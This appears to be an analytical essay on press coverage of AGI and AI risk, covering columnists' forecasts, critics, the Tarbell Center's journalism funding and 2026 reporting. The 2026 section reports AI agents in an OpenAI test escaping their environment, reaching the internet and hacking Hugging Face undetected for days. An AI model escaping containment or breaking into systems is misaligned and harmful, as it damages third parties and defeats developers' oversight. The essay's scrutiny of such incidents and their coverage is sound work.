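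In March 2025 two New York Times columnists joined Newton. Ezra Klein, interviewing President Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan, said that "person after person" from AI labs and government had told him AGI was about to arrive, probably within two to three years. In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) predicted that at least one company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He expected people to argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought the arguments mostly wouldn't matter because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence anyway.

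In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero". He listed four abilities that models still lacked, such as keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and noted that he had given the same list in a 2001 book. He also accused Klein, one of the country's most prominent journalists, of leaving out the contrary evidence, including the mixed reviews of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and an admission by Microsoft's chief executive that AI had so far done little for GDP. Hashim made the opposite complaint, that newsrooms were dismissing AGI.

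Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker made the most durable of the four arguments, because his holds up even if AGI is decades away. In an April 2025 interview about his essay *Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?*, included in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, he described two possible futures. In one, AI learns to improve itself and people have little chance to intervene. In the other, the technology takes a while to develop, and parents, teachers and legislators can decide what they want from it. He pointed out that schools were only now discussing phone bans, long after phones had changed how children live, and he wanted the discussion of AI to start sooner.

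### Max Read's answer

Columbia Journalism Review asked Max Read, a technology critic, about these columns in April 2025. Read denied that journalists had been underestimating AI. He said that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had been a huge driver of the latest hype. The month before, in a newsletter titled *The AI backlash backlash*, he had asked whom the columns were meant to answer. Newton named Marcus but admitted that Marcus didn't quite hold the view in question, and Klein named nobody. Read thought they were responding to a dismissive mood on social media.

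Read and Hashim could both be right, since a few famous columnists may believe in AGI while most reporters scoff at it. Neither of them counted how many journalists hold each view. Studies of how heavily AI coverage relies on industry sources give Read some support, but they mostly concern coverage of products.

His main objection was to the term AGI, which has no accepted, measurable definition. He complained that people use it for anything from a superintelligence to software that does "email jobs". A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI contained one of the few verifiable definitions, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes OpenAI's charter, which instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's systems could generate those profits without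 meeting the charter's definition.

Read also said the term AGI makes people wait for a single dramatic moment, though they should be watching changes already under way. He argued that it helps the companies too, because a journalist who announces that AGI is coming makes it easier for them to raise money, and a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have let the company leave its partnership with Microsoft.

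Read still found AI useful. He wrote that its output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he used it to transcribe audio, and he was happy to compare it to the printing press. That concession limits the force of his objection to the word. Even if Klein had described the expected abilities without it, Klein's questions about jobs and war would still need answers.

### Belief in AGI as a conspiracy theory

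Six months after Read wanted journalists to drop the term, Will Douglas Heaven attacked the idea itself in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). His 2023 essay had examined why people came to believe the extinction warnings. In the new essay he also covers the promises of abundance, and he argues that belief in AGI distorts investment and policy. He concludes that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology" but a dream.

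He thinks the belief resembles a conspiracy theory in several ways. People keep believing when predictions fail. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, believers moved their predictions to later dates but didn't question the goal. Insiders are flattered to think they can see a truth that others miss, and they also hope for salvation. Finally, a powerful group is at work behind the scenes, although in this case it is the companies promoting the theory.

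Heaven's history of the term supports Read's complaint. Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and hadn't felt he needed one.

In the essay, which MIT Technology Review published in a series on conspiracy theories, Heaven admits that the analogy is imperfect and that many of the field's results are "jaw-dropping". The larger problem, as with his 2023 essay, is that people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, turned the comparison on the sceptics, telling Heaven that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI won't happen. Newton had similarly accused sceptics of finding a new test each time a model passed the old one.

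Heaven's one argument about the machines themselves is that intelligence is not a quantity companies can keep increasing, because people who are brilliant in one area are often poor in others. That is a good reason to expect AI to be uneven, as METR later found in its tests, but an uneven machine could still outperform people at most paid work.

### Three disputes in one

These writers conflate three disputes: whether the abilities are coming, whether "AGI" is a useful name for them, and who benefits from the coverage.

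Later evidence about AI's abilities favours the columnists. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Marcus had written in March 2025 that AI was a "long, long, long way" from matching the originality of top human scientists, and Read had written the same month that progress seemed to be slowing. Both judgements now look wrong. Marcus's forecast about AGI could still prove right, since his three years run until March 2028. He also expected some of AI's weaknesses to disappear quickly and others to persist, which fits METR's finding that models remain worse at work that can't be checked automatically.

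Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but they have no way to check whether its author is "generally" intelligent. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because one was thinking of office work and the other of scientific discovery. Reporters can avoid this problem by naming the task the system performed.

It also doesn't settle who benefits from the coverage. A company gains from a story about an astonishing result whether or not the story is true. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, and Sam Altman said something similar about Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023.

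The proof makes it more plausible that people could build a machine that outsmarts them, which is one of Karina Vold's three premises for existential risk. It is not evidence for the other two, that people would lose control of such a machine and that it would do something terrible.

### Who pays for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center responds to thin coverage of AI by paying for more of it. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, which one of its employees wrote in a personal capacity in early 2025, argues that outlets that depend on clicks have little incentive to fund deep reporting, although such reporting can change what companies do. For example, OpenAI changed its restrictive non-disclosure agreements after Vox exposed them. The post cites Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding Tarbell's fellows. The post gives no method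 for the estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess.

The post also complained that many outlets treated AGI as marketing hype. A commenter objected that scepticism about rapid progress is a legitimate view and that support for journalism should not depend on rejecting it. The employee called this "really fair pushback" and agreed that calling AGI marketing hype was "not baseless".

Tarbell's own money comes mostly from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. These are two of the funders that Nirit Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to mention.

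Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the center announced a much larger programme in October 2026. The center plans to spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first grants are $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Roose and Newton make in partnership with NPR. So two of the columnists who told colleagues to take AGI seriously now receive money from an organisation that wants the same thing. The grant came long after their articles, though Newton had already worked with Tarbell through Platformer.

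*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes firewalls between donors and the center's work, and between the center and the newsrooms it funds. The center also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered in Platformer's editorial decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell's claim that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

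Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an openly partisan article, calls the center an influence operation for a "left-wing tech billionaire". Several of its figures can be compared with other accounts:

| Dossier's claim | Other accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Tarbell pays up to $20,000 a story | Correct for the June 2026 round, which offered $1,000 to $20,000 |
| The average is over $7,600 an article | Within that range, but Dossier does not show its calculation |
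| Fellows work in newsrooms for up to two years | The current fellowship lasts one year, nine months of it in a newsroom |
| Open Philanthropy supplies a "significant part" of the money | An understatement, since the share is 89% |

The range comes from Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, and the length of the placement comes from Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Abu-Fadel puts Tarbell's earlier grants at about $400,000 over four years, which would pay for about 50 articles at Dossier's average. That is far too few to explain the tone of the national press, as Dossier suggests, though the fellows write many more.

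Dossier's best argument, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that an organisation that chooses which pitches to fund influences the coverage even if it never edits the articles. Tarbell's fundraising page on Manifund strengthens this argument by listing journalists' scepticism about transformative AI arriving within 20 years alongside problems such as understaffed beats. However, the priorities for the new grants are much broader than extinction and include lobbying, labour markets, China and AI's "transformative potential". A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desks, but neither Dossier nor Tarbell offers such a comparison.

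Other funders have views and interests too. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that OpenAI is giving a fellowship programme for news organisations $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating AI's current effects, and accuses Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Dossier's point about selection applies to the Pulitzer Center as much as to Tarbell, though the two would probably choose different stories.

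## 2026: coverage of AI agent incidents and the September extinction warnings

Until 2026, reporters covering existential risk had little evidence beyond forecasts and laboratory tests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Perrigo (2026) reported in the Time article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees had not directed or overseen the attack and did not know about it for several days.

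Early coverage did not settle how serious the incident was. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities, and the FBI would not comment. On August 26, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a separate report by METR.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Five days later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread's views at 169 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic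 did not have a plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on September 12 for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as worrying that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. President Trump replied on September 14 that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he posted six times that day and compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects.

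### What NBC and ABC broadcast

Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* on September 14 by saying "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown because humanity was at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, said people should be "extremely worried" and described the Hugging Face attack. Guthrie then raised the possibility of "apocalyptic outcomes". The next evening, David Muir led ABC's *World News Tonight* with Trump's rejection of the warnings. Muir told viewers that a former AI researcher had put the chance of AI killing all humans in a decade at more than 10%.

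These quotations come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), whose columnist chose them as examples of panic, so they may not be typical of either programme.

Muir seems to have misattributed the 10% figure. paddo attributes it to Anthropic's alignment lead, and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* also credits another Anthropic safety specialist rather than Coxon. The mistake made the news sound less remarkable than it was, because viewers could attribute a former employee's estimate to a grudge, but this one came from someone still working on the problem at Anthropic.

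### What the critics objected to

The Fox News columnist accused the networks of offering "Forecasts, not facts", but Guthrie's opening line was about a real event, as the heads of several AI companies had just asked for a slowdown. Tyrangiel's example was also a fact, and the columnist repeats it without dispute, even writing that the bots acted "independently". The complaint is fairer about the step from a cyberattack to the apocalypse. An attack on one company's systems doesn't show how software would kill everyone, and nothing the column quotes from either programme explains how it might.

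Karl Bode (2026), a technology journalist, was harsher. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he accused the press of spending weeks persuading people that software was now as aware as a human being and about to wipe out the species. He said Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" for this. He thinks the story helps companies overstate what their software can do, distances executives from their own bad choices, and draws attention away from pollution, harm to workers and the weakening of US regulators.

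Bode's summary is only half right. The networks reported a danger to all of humanity, but neither Guthrie nor Muir mentions awareness in the passages that Fox's columnist quotes. Coxon's first post was about "self-improving superintelligence", a term for ability rather than awareness. A program can beat any human at chess or break into computers without being aware of anything.

Bode's portrait of Coxon is also incomplete. He writes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months but doesn't mention his work at OpenAI. He also writes that Coxon spoke up after making "a small fortune". Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his stock options. Both could be true, because Coxon may have earned a lot at OpenAI, but someone who wanted money would have waited for the options.

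His claim that reporters were too impressed by Coxon is more convincing. The New York Times told listeners that Coxon's resignation was a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Coxon later said on Fox News that he agreed with Trump that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. That is a reason to be careful with his judgement about scientific forecasts, though it has no bearing on what he saw at the two companies.

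Trump and Bode both dismissed the warnings, but they disagree about whom the warnings serve. Bode makes the familiar argument that they are marketing, and adds that the fear will help companies obtain laws that protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The fall in AI stocks during the warnings fits Trump's account of the companies' interests better than Bode's, but an established company could still gain from rules that hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt it.

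In his essay *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, which Downes (2026) summarizes under the same title, journalism professor Jeff Jarvis argues that reporters should investigate the beliefs of AI executives. Critics group these beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Jarvis says news media instead "lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat self-interested company heads as experts. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the essay overstated and crude but "not wrong".

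Executives with this much money and political access deserve such reporting. It would explain why they want to build these systems, and might explain why they disagree about the risks, which Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls overblown. But it couldn't replace reporting on the July attack, because the agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of what Altman believes about the far future.

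Hugh Linehan made a milder complaint in The Irish Times. The subheading of *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) called the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers". Nobody can give readers a reliable probability of extinction, so the shortage is unavoidable on that question. Reporters can answer smaller questions, such as what happened in July, who knew about it and what the company changed afterwards. They can also return to forecasts that have a date, such as Amodei's 6 to 12 months, which falls between March and September 2027.

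### Whether there was no evidence

Bode is right that nobody has shown that AI is about to kill everyone. Personal estimates of more than 10% are not measurements, however many people make them. But if he means that the alarm had no basis, the documents show otherwise.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, meaning methods their makers did not intend. OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models. This is evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents for a time. Bode mentions "agentic AI hacks" as the reason Coxon spoke up, so he knew of the evidence and evidently thought little of it.

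OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Bode published on September 24, during the pause, and told his readers that nobody was slowing down. He may not have known about the pause. It lasted less than two weeks, so he could still say that the companies had not slowed down for long. But OpenAI would not have stopped work on its best models over a danger it had made up for the press.

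Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the public sees its models. The first is more believable because it includes embarrassing details that an advertisement for powerful software would probably have left out. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

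Some journalists thought the alarm was justified. Tyrangiel said so on NBC, and Perrigo called the July attack the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about. Kevin Frazier, who hosts Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Drew, 2026), credited two reporters, Jared Perlo of NBC News and Rocket Drew of The Information, with a "pivotal role" in helping lawmakers and regulators follow the field. But his praise is weak evidence because he was introducing them as guests, and it was for their scoops over several years, not September's broadcasts.

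### Whether an AI can "go rogue"

On September 23 the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a warning on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics.

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the objections, several from people who work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs clearly think, and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He wrote that people use mental words all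 the time "without literal commitment".

Shevlin's objection is the best of these because it doesn't depend on what AI is. A driver can say that a satnav "thinks" the car is in a field without believing that it has a mind. But many readers aren't sure whether a chatbot has a mind, while everyone knows a satnav doesn't. The AP also combined a practical rule with a philosophical claim that the rule doesn't need, since an editor can ask reporters to describe what a system did without first deciding whether it understands anything.

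The AP doesn't always follow its own advice. Nine days before the warning, its story on Trump's posts referred to hacks that showed AI agents can "conspire to deceive humans". The AP's stylebook also describes software as able to act. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the stylebook's May edition added an entry that describes AI agents as systems designed to "act autonomously" for a person or institution.

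Anika Collier Navaroli defended the warning in her advice column for Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. She argued that AI companies use human language to avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into the systems, and that journalists who borrow the language make the problem worse. She illustrated this with a story from the family holiday she was on when the Hugging Face story broke. A niece or nephew got an iPad onto the hotel Wi-Fi without help, having remembered from an earlier trip that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Navaroli jokingly asked whether this "agent" had escaped containment or attained superintelligence, then explained that the child was just very motivated and good at spotting patterns.

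Her example also works against her. An adult who found out that the child had gone online would want to know that nobody told the child to, but would also ask who was supposed to be watching. Saying that a model did something without instructions doesn't excuse its developer, any more than saying that the child did it excuses the adults.

The facts of the July attack strengthen the argument about responsibility. OpenAI had seen models escape in late May, so a reader who blames the models misses the decision to let the evaluation continue. The word "rogue" suggests a sudden rebellion that nobody could have foreseen. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in 2022 against attributing agency to AI, and Gebru and Bender later applied the same criticism to "going rogue". Brookings makes a similar case about headlines in which AI "lies" or "schemes", and recommends more operational language to support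 accountability. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, adds that human terms can exaggerate the threat.

Finding better words is harder. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest giving agency to people instead of systems. Their example, changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", reads naturally. They also propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which headline writers are unlikely to adopt. They admit that some of their rewordings are clunky.

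The July attack shows where their rule breaks down. Perrigo's article ran with a photo caption that described a hacking campaign "by rogue OpenAI models", which as a headline would be:

*Rogue OpenAI models hack Hugging Face*

If a person has to be the one who acts, this turns into "OpenAI uses its models to hack Hugging Face", which is false, because nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. A more accurate version is:

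*OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, and staff didn't know for days*

The models are still the subject of the verb, as a virus is when it infects a computer. But readers now learn from the headline whose models they were, what the company was doing with them and how badly it was monitoring them. From August 26, a reporter could have added that OpenAI had seen earlier escapes. The new version is more than twice as long, which is a drawback on a phone screen. If only a few words fit, "OpenAI models hack Hugging Face" omits only one important fact, that nobody told the models to do it, and the reporter can include that in the first sentence of the story.

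### Whether the coverage is too negative

The critics of September's coverage worked from a handful of examples. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined 12,924 articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They compared the 8,924 articles that were mainly about AI with 4,000 others, a thousand from each region, that came up in the same search but were about something else.

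Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the article's tone. They varied the wording of the prompts in eight ways, since small changes can affect a model's answers. In a check of 100 articles, human readers found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

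The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation. North American articles were also far more likely to be negative, but this was true of both groups:

| Estimated chance that an article is negative | North America | Other three regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

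The North American press was less negative about AI than about other subjects. Before adjustment, North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those published elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. They conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting rather than a special worry about AI.

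One weakness of the comparison is that the tone questions in the study's appendix ask how the story represents AI, which makes little sense for an article on another subject. If the models took this literally, the second row of the table is only a rough measure of general negativity. The list of cautionary keywords is also broad enough to include "privacy", "trust" and "transparency", so an article about data protection counts as cautionary even if it never mentions a catastrophe.

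Piper and Pearman compared articles with other articles, not with what AI systems had done, so a cautionary tone would not show that coverage is exaggerated. The other regions are not a neutral standard either. The study's two Chinese sources were the state-owned China Daily and the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, a developer of AI models. A difference in tone could mean that American papers are too gloomy or that these two are too cheerful. The articles also end in September 2024, two years before the broadcasts that Bode and the Fox columnist criticized. If the study had run longer, an accurate report of the July attack would almost certainly have counted as negative.
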